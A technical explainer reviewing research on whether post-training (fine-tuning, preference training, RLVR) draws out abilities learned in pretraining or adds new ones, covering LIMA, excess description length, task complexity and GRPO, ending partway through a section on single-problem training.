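# How post-training draws out abilities learned in pretraining, and what this means for real-world performance and forecasts

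## Pretraining, post-training and what elicitation means

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, go through two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. It turns the base model into one that follows instructions, works through problems and operates other software. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

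Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. Some think it mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has but seldom shows, while others think it can also add abilities that the model didn't gain in pretraining. A lot of money depends on the answer. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures that Lambert reproduces, that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

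### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the text, so almost any text will do. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual quantity at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories select from a raw pool 10 to 20 times as large.

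Log-perplexity measures how well the model predicts. It is also called cross-entropy loss and, for a base model, pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true token, then averaging the results. For example, suppose each word in "Water boils at 100 degrees" is one token, and a model starting from "Water" gives the following invented probabilities.

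| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | boils | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Water boils | at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Water boils at | 100 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Water boils at 100 | degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The logarithms add up to 4.83, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.21. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 3.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. If a better model gave "boils" a probability of 0.20 and the other probabilities stayed the same, log-perplexity would drop to 0.86 and perplexity to 2.4. Researchers compute these figures on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training, so that memorising passages doesn't improve a model's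 score.

The same number also measures compression. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with logarithms to base 2, each term is the number of bits a coding program needs to store that token using the model's predictions. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) reports a test of this on English news articles published a year after the release of Qwen3, a family of open models from China. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. These figures exclude the size of the models, which are much larger than the articles. The models can hardly have memorised news that appeared after their release, so they must have relied on regularities of English and of the world that still held a year later.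 The larger model needed 1.87 bits per byte on *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a language largely of his own making, so a loss figure means little unless one knows which text it was measured on.

Predicting text teaches a model more than word order. In the table, predicting "at" takes only English grammar, but predicting "100" takes a fact about water and a guess about the writer, since an American cookbook would more likely have 212. Elsewhere the next token may depend on a step of algebra or the position in a chess game. To keep lowering its loss over trillions of such tokens, a model has to learn some of the facts and processes that produced them.

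A base model also has to predict bad writing. Its training text includes careful textbooks, hurried forum replies, and both right and wrong homework answers, and its loss is lowest when it predicts each of them as it was actually written. The model can therefore continue a maths problem as a good solver or a poor one would, and which is more likely depends on the preceding text.

### From continuing text to answering questions

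Lambert illustrates what post-training changes by giving two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both models named George W. Bush. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list of officeholders might. Tülu 3 405B, which is that base model after post-training, answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped. If asked a direct question such as "Why is the sky blue?", a base model may well explain, but it may also produce four more questions from a children's quiz, because many pages containing that question continue that way.

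Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and answers worth imitating, written by people or other models, and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but computed only on the answer tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 such examples in 2022, by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. The most visible change is that the model now answers prompts, in the format and tone of the examples.

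In the next stage, preference training, a person or, often now, another model compares two answers to the same prompt, such as two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and picks the better one. This works well for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of answer A beating answer B is σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. A later and simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Both methods make answers more direct, more conversational and more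 useful to the person asking.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose solutions a program can check, by comparing the final answer in mathematics or running tests on code. The model writes its own attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This requires no example solutions to imitate and no subjective judgments of quality. The model comes to solve the problems more often, and it usually also writes longer working and checks more of its own steps. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model in January 2025.

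Developers sometimes depart from this conventional order. R1 itself alternated supervised and reinforcement stages, and several 2026 recipes first train a set of specialist models and then train a single final model to reproduce their behavior.

### One attempt and many attempts

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, a process called sampling. Two runs from the same prompt can differ from the first token, and because every later prediction depends on the text so far, they may produce very different answers. The same model can therefore solve a problem on one run and fail on the next.

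A model's performance depends heavily on whether it writes out its working, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In one test problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of a school, and the model has to work out how many students attend the school. A model that answers immediately has to get to 1,251 in one step, while a model that first writes that half of 834 is 417 can then multiply that number by three. However, a mistake in one step can make all the later steps wrong.

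Researchers therefore report success together with the number of attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time looks like a failure at pass@1, but its pass@50 is 92%. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, pass@*k* stays at zero for any number of attempts. Comparing pass@1 with pass@*k* is a rough first way to tell an ability that a model rarely shows from one it lacks.

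### Elicitation and capability creation

Elicitation means getting a person or a model to reliably use an ability they already have. Suppose a waiter grew up speaking Portuguese but has only ever used English at work. If his manager asks him to greet and talk with some guests in Portuguese, he can do it that same evening. A colleague who has never heard the language would need a year of lessons to do the same, and teaching her would be capability creation. Until the manager asks, someone watching the two at work couldn't tell which of them speaks Portuguese.

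Language models present the same difficulty. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can score the same before training whether an ability is latent or absent, and that its score can rise with more training data in either case. They add that the difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching an absent one takes more of both, in more predictable amounts.

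Language models give nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in a strict sense a base model can already write any proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. Elicitation is training that makes behaviours within the set more probable, including those that almost never appear in one attempt but do appear in many. Capability creation is training that enlarges the set. What counts as accessible depends on the budget, since a solution that appears once in a million samples is within reach of a laboratory but not of a student with a laptop. Anyone who claims that a model "already had" an ability should therefore say how many attempts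 they are allowing.

We also can't tell from the name of a training method whether it adds new abilities or draws out existing ones. Li and Liu note that supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a much stronger model may add new abilities. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model may only amplify what the base model already did.

Elicitation can be seen unusually clearly when it involves no training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) took Olmo-3-7B, a small base model with openly published training data, and fixed the first two tokens of every response as a full stop with two line breaks, then the word "Okay". The model generated the rest. Its pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement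 learning. The researchers chose the opening without using any correct answers. They searched among openings to which the model already assigned high probability and kept the one that led to the most agreement among its sampled answers. Longer responses alone don't explain the gain, since some other openings produced responses twice as long and scored below the unmodified model. The two tokens contain no mathematics, so the ability to solve the extra problems must already have been in the weights. This result comes from one small model on problems with checkable answers, and may not hold for harder work.

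### Lambert's elicitation theory

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, presents the view that post-training works mostly in this way, by "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". Lambert compares it to a Formula 1 season. Teams arrive with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 after his group improved its post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. This large gain from post-training could also have come from teaching the model new skills.

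Lambert distances himself from the older "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that post-training teaches little beyond style and format. He grants that post-training can teach new skills but thinks it is an inefficient way to do so. He adds that because it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This assumption is the essay's weak point, because it lets nearly any improvement count as elicitation. The theory needs tests that could disprove it.

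The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also unclear, because many laboratories now insert mid-training between them, a late stretch of pretraining-style learning on selected data such as worked reasoning. Interconnects counts it as post-training, while Wang and colleagues count it as part of making their base model. If a model picks up its reasoning habits during mid-training, the first usage would attribute them to post-training and the second to the base model, even if everyone agreed about what happened.

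Others hold similar views. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the surrounding software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act) lets it apply the knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Lambert has become a little more guarded. In his March 2026 talk, he still held that base models set the ceiling, but he said the core question was whether ever larger reinforcement learning runs only elicit more from the base model or teach it something new.

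The first question is which abilities the base model must already have for post-training to work, and whether enough reinforcement learning can make up for missing ones. The second is what pretraining loss can predict. If a finished model's abilities mostly come from its base model, then measuring the base model should tell us a good deal about the finished one. Laboratories can already estimate the loss from planned computing power, using formulas known as scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. SemiAnalysis estimates that this reinforcement learning now uses most of the computing power.

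## How little training it takes to draw out an ability

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities gained its first strong support in 2023, from experiments that used very little training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) fine-tuned LLaMa, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without any preference training or reinforcement learning. Forums and how-to websites supplied 750 of the examples, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all kept the tone of a helpful assistant. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

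The researchers then showed crowd workers LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts beside those of commercial systems. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of GPT-4, the best model of the day, in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. When Zhou and colleagues gave a smaller model up to 16 times as many question-and-answer pairs from one website, its answers were rated no more helpful. More varied training data did improve LIMA's conversation, as adding 30 sample conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised its share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45% to 76%.

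They explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got similar results without changing any weights. They placed a description of the assistant's role and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before each question and let the base model continue the text. OpenAI's models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 with a bare template to 4.33, a little short of its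 chat version's 4.47. In one exchange, the prompted Mistral model correctly answered that Facebook's company had changed its name to Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not.

Lin and colleagues also looked at which tokens post-training changes. They had Llama-2's chat version write answers to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat version's choice of token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the large differences were on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models agreed where the answer named a dog breed and gave its weight.

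These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model was given the chat version's answer up to that point, so it never had to open the answer well or recover from a bad start. The remaining 7.8% also comes to about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a single token can determine whether a calculation is right.

### Does learning from few examples show that the ability was there?

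A thousand post-training examples contain very little about cooking, astronomy or tenancy law, yet a model trained on them can answer questions about all three. It must have learned what it needed for those answers in pretraining, because that is its only other source of information.

If a model can state facts after a little training on examples that don't contain them, it's hard to dispute that it had already learned those facts. Nobody could work out a dog's weight from three sample exchanges about other things. Skills are less clear, because a learner can pick up a new skill quickly by building on an old one. A waiter who speaks Spanish might manage Portuguese after a few weeks of lessons, though he can't hold a conversation in it today. Learning it that quickly would show that he started with something useful, but not that he already knew Portuguese.

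The argument also assumes that the model really has the ability after training. The early experiments tested this mainly by asking people or other models which answer they preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They trained one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers, using the same instructions as the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1%. GPT-4o was evidently rewarding a pleasant manner in answers that were mostly wrong. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence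 of any ability beyond conversation.

Raghavendra and colleagues went on to train models from three families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where they had that many. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions and answering questions that take several steps. On all of them the score rose as a power law,

*P* ∝ *D*<sup>1/*b*</sup>,

where *P* is the score, *D* the number of examples and *b* a constant for each model and task. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor. If *b* were 8, for instance, the factor would be about 1.33, and a model that scored 30% after 100 examples would score 40% after 1,000 and 53% after 10,000. The law has to break down somewhere, since no score can pass 100%, but within the range they tested the scores showed no sign of levelling off after the first thousand examples.

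To find out what the models were learning from the extra examples, they had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

This disproves one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a small set of examples is enough to get the best performance from a model. But a score that rises with training doesn't by itself show that the training added a new ability. Further examples might teach a model to reason, or they might make it use the reasoning it learned in pretraining more reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Wang and colleagues showed that the second is a real possibility by setting the first two tokens of a base model's answers.

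### Style in the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce a list of numbers, *h*, that summarises the text so far. A final output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to give each possible next token a score. They froze everything in the base model except this last step and trained an adjustment to *W* so that the base model's next-token probabilities matched those of the chat version as closely as possible. This adjustment can make the model prefer "To find the total" to a bare heading, but it can't change how the earlier layers combine the numbers in a question. The results for two sizes of Llama-2 were as follows.

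| Model | Grade-school maths, 7B | Grade-school maths, 13B | Toxicity score, 7B | Toxicity score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Base model with adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adjusting the output layer was enough to remove all toxic answers, and it did the same on a test of harmful requests. In mathematics, it recovered an average of 58% of the chat version's gain over the base model. One problem was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just added 68, 80 and 55. With the adjusted output layer, it worked in steps and got the right cost for each item ($204, $160 and $330), but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694.

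A change of style brought back more than half of the gain in mathematics, probably because the new style includes writing out the working. The rest of the gain needed changes deeper in the network. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is more than superficial, which is true if "superficial" means confined to the output layer. But pretraining may have left an ability in the earlier layers that post-training can bring out only by adjusting those layers, and in this experiment that would count as deep knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where post-training made its changes, and much weaker evidence of whether the ability was new.

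### Long reasoning from a small training set

When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, attention shifted from chat to long reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Few people would call this ability a matter of style, yet the 2025 model s1 learned it from about 1,000 worked examples. Yang (2026), one of s1's developers, reports in his doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, that s1 matched o1-preview. He argues that the pretrained weights must already have held the ability.

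A model can learn more from a thousand examples of reasoning than from a thousand chat answers, because each example may show, over thousands of tokens, how to split up a problem, notice a mistake and backtrack. If a stronger model wrote the examples, they may also contain methods that the model being trained had never used. Li and Liu warn that supervised fine-tuning can add abilities in this case.

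One way to check whether a few examples teach an ability or draw it out is to give the same examples to different models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. The version with 32 billion weights reasoned substantially better afterwards, while the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion improved slightly or got worse. If the examples had contained the whole skill, the small models should have gained from them too, so the large model must have had some advantage to begin with. It may have had the ability already, or it may just learn faster. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from the same data. All three models were "Instruct" versions, which had already been through post-training, so the large model's advantage need not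 have come from pretraining.

The small models got better at predicting held-out examples of the reasoning text, but their answers hardly improved. They had learned what such reasoning looks like without being able to carry it out. Zhou and colleagues saw the reverse with LIMA. As fine-tuning went on, the model's perplexity on held-out forum answers got worse, normally a sign of overfitting, while its own answers improved. Held-out loss during fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to whether an ability has emerged.

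Counting examples is also a crude way to measure training. An example can be one word or several pages, and a model may learn a lot or nothing from it. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains from a single problem. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure more directly how much information a model needs before it shows an ability.

### Training a handful of parameters

One approach limits how much of the model may change. A model's parameters are its weights, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts billions of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that trained only a few parameters, picked at random, and left the rest as they were. The results are given as a share of the gap between the untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one:

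share recovered = (score with few parameters − score before training) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − score before training).

For example, if a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a version that scores 50% has recovered half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, and this pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes.

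At the usual 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. Two sentences are too short to teach someone how to solve a range of reading or reasoning problems, but they could easily be enough to tell someone who already knows how that it is time to do it. The researchers also chose the parameters at random, so the choice itself carried no information, as it would have if they had searched billions of weights for the best hundred.

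If the ability were absent, a hundred parameters would be too few to store it, and the share recovered should stay close to zero until training could change enough of the model to hold it. The measure could still mislead if full fine-tuning taught only the answer format and not the skill, because the gap would then be small and a few parameters might close nearly all of it. A high share is therefore evidence of a latent ability only when full fine-tuning produces a large improvement. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes the method only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

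### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure instead how much a model learns from its training examples. Their method treats the loss on each answer as its storage cost in bits. It adds up these costs during the first pass through the training examples, always taking the loss on an answer just before the model trains on it. Later answers tend to cost less, because the model has learned from the earlier ones. When training is over, the researchers measure the finished model's average loss on held-out examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

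EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>*n*</sub>) − *n* × *L*<sub>test</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the cost of answer *i* before the model has trained on it, *n* is the number of examples and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average cost for a new answer. The subtraction takes away whatever remains unpredictable even after training. What is left is the information that the model took from the examples and can apply to new ones.

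The following invented figures are for three models that each train on eight examples. Before training, each model has a loss of 4 bits on every answer, meaning it gives the correct answer a probability of one in 16.

| Case | Cost of each answer before training on it (bits) | Final cost of a new answer | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 − 4 = 4 bits |
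| Ability learned from the examples | 4, 4, 3.5, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 0.5 | 24 − 4 = 20 bits |
| Random answers, nothing to learn | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 32 − 32 = 0 bits |

The first two models perform as well as each other both before and after training, so testing them only at those two points wouldn't reveal how they differ. The model with the latent ability needed one example to identify the task, while the other built up the skill example by example and took in five times as much information.

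A single example can help so much because it may only need to show the model which task to do. Given "What is 2 + 2?", the model could output "4", rewrite the sum as "2 × 2" or comment that the addition is easy. The model can already do the arithmetic, and one sample answer shows which kind of reply the user wants.

A low EDL doesn't by itself show that an ability was latent, because EDL is also close to zero when training fails to teach an ability the model lacks, as in the third row. When training does teach a missing ability, EDL is large, as in the second row. The sign of elicitation is a low EDL together with a big improvement on new problems.

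Donoway and colleagues find that in elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start as the training set grows, because the model learns most from the first examples. In teaching, it can rise at first. Suppose a task involves ten ideas, each example illustrates one of them at random, and the model can't solve new problems properly until it has met all ten. It will need about 29 examples on average to see them all, and the examples become more useful as it gets closer. Learning the answer format can obscure this pattern, since models pick up format early whether or not they have the ability, so the researchers advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

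Their most convincing experiment controls what the model knows beforehand. They took a task that a model had to be taught, first trained the model on a related skill such as multiplication, and then measured the original task again. The task now looked like elicitation, and the information needed to learn it fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The researchers knew the skill was present because they had trained it in, which isn't the case with an ordinary base model. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when an ability is latent, a few bits from a single example are often enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

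The experiment also shows that preparation, as EDL measures it, is a matter of degree. A model that has learned multiplication under another notation needs to learn only a little more to do the new task, much as the Spanish speaker does to speak Portuguese. EDL measures how much a model still had to learn, but a researcher has to decide how small that amount must be for the model to count as already having the ability. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work, so researchers can't yet use EDL to determine whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

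### Task complexity

Prompts, examples and trained parameters are all ways of giving a model information. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score. The program may also use a model's weights, θ, without their counting towards its length:

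*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* using θ ≥ δ }.

Without a model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English and plan calculations. With the right model, it might need only a few lines of code and a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

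No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest one that reached each score. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, others contained compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and the longest contained trained weights. The researchers' figures are therefore upper bounds on the true complexity.

The main tests used base models from before mid-training, which avoids the dispute over whether mid-training belongs to pretraining. Without any help, Olmo 3 32B and two smaller models solved less than 30% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which is the Python script itself, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little more.

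Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A model may need very little information to reach a good score on a task and far more to reach an excellent one, so steady gains from extra examples don't conflict with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis. But under this version, whether an ability is superficial is no longer a yes-or-no question, and they decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for an ability to count. They also tested the output-layer method of Chen and colleagues, which gave long programs with low scores, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to changes in the output layer.

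They repeated the search on models with random weights to see what an absent ability looks like. Olmo 3 7B reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. So if an ability is missing, short programs should achieve almost nothing, and the score should rise only when the program is long enough to supply the skill. A model with random weights is an extreme case, though, because it lacks English as well as arithmetic. A model that had read widely but never seen any mathematics would be a better comparison.

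They also compared base models with their post-trained versions. Base Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. Base SmolLM3, a smaller open model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights, so the best program was in effect a complete retrained copy of the model. That figure is probably much too high, because the compressed training data came to only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same copy. After post-training, program length made little difference beyond 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes.

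This fall, from megabytes or gigabytes to about a kilobyte, could mean that post-training brought pretrained knowledge to the surface, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret it, or that it taught the model grade-school mathematics from nothing. The program would be equally short in either case, because the skill would already be in the weights. They acknowledge that the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K, which could explain part of the fall. SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, higher than any program had achieved with the base model, so either post-training added something or nobody has yet found the right program for the base model. The 545-byte program is better evidence for elicitation because it worked on a model that had received no post-training.

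## How reinforcement learning makes rare solutions common

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only strengthen solutions that the model finds by itself, but it works well for a solution that the model finds only once in fifty attempts.

### One training step

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RLVR that DeepSeek introduced. The training program picks a problem and has the model attempt it several times, say 16. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

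*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

The program adjusts the model's weights to make every token of an attempt slightly more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The adjustment is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
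|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (none) |

When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, which is how a rare solution starts to become more common. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Spurious Rewards* that a model doesn't change at all if every attempt gets a reward of zero.

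The checker grades only the final answer, so training reinforces a lucky guess after bad reasoning as strongly as a sound solution. GRPO limits sudden changes with clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. Many versions also penalize drifting from the starting model. The updated model then generates new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

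### The optimum under a penalty

The penalty makes it possible to work out where training would end up if it ran perfectly. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) its probability after training. In the version that Li and Liu analyse, training looks for the *q* that maximises

Σ *q*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ *q*(*y*) ln[*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)].

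The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far *q* has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. At the best *q*, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to *q*(*y*), which is *R*(*y*) − β ln[*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)] − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for *q*(*y*) gives

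*q*(*y*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward.

Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. The probability of a correct answer is multiplied by exp(5), about 148.4, and the probability of a wrong answer by 1. This gives weights of 0.02 × 148.4 = 2.97 for correct answers and 0.98 for wrong ones, so the new success rate is 2.97 ÷ (2.97 + 0.98), or about 75%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates and shows how often a group of 16 attempts by the base model would contain at least one success to learn from.

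| Base success rate | Success rate at the optimum | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 2% | 75% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 1.6% |
| One in a billion | One in 6.7 million | One in 62.5 million |

In Li and Liu's terms, a jump in success rate from 2% to 75% is elicitation, though it can look like a new ability, because the base model already solved the problem about once in 50 attempts. A solution that the base model finds once in a billion attempts remains negligibly rare after training.

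In practice, the penalty is often too weak to be the main limit on training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, set β to 0.001, and adding the penalty hardly changed their results (70.8% with it on one benchmark, 71.4% without). According to the formula, training with a β this small would make even the one-in-a-billion solution nearly certain. Real training doesn't get there because the model would need about a billion attempts to produce that solution once. The number of attempts a laboratory can run is therefore the tighter limit, at least when partial solutions earn no reward.

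The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. If training makes the model check its arithmetic more often on one problem, it will probably do so on others too. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of shift in a comparison of two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights, one of them trained with RLVR. The RLVR model used the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates more often and the less effective ones less often.

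### Training on a single problem

If RLVR mainly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, it might need very few problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. They filled every batch with copies of it, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave nearly the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

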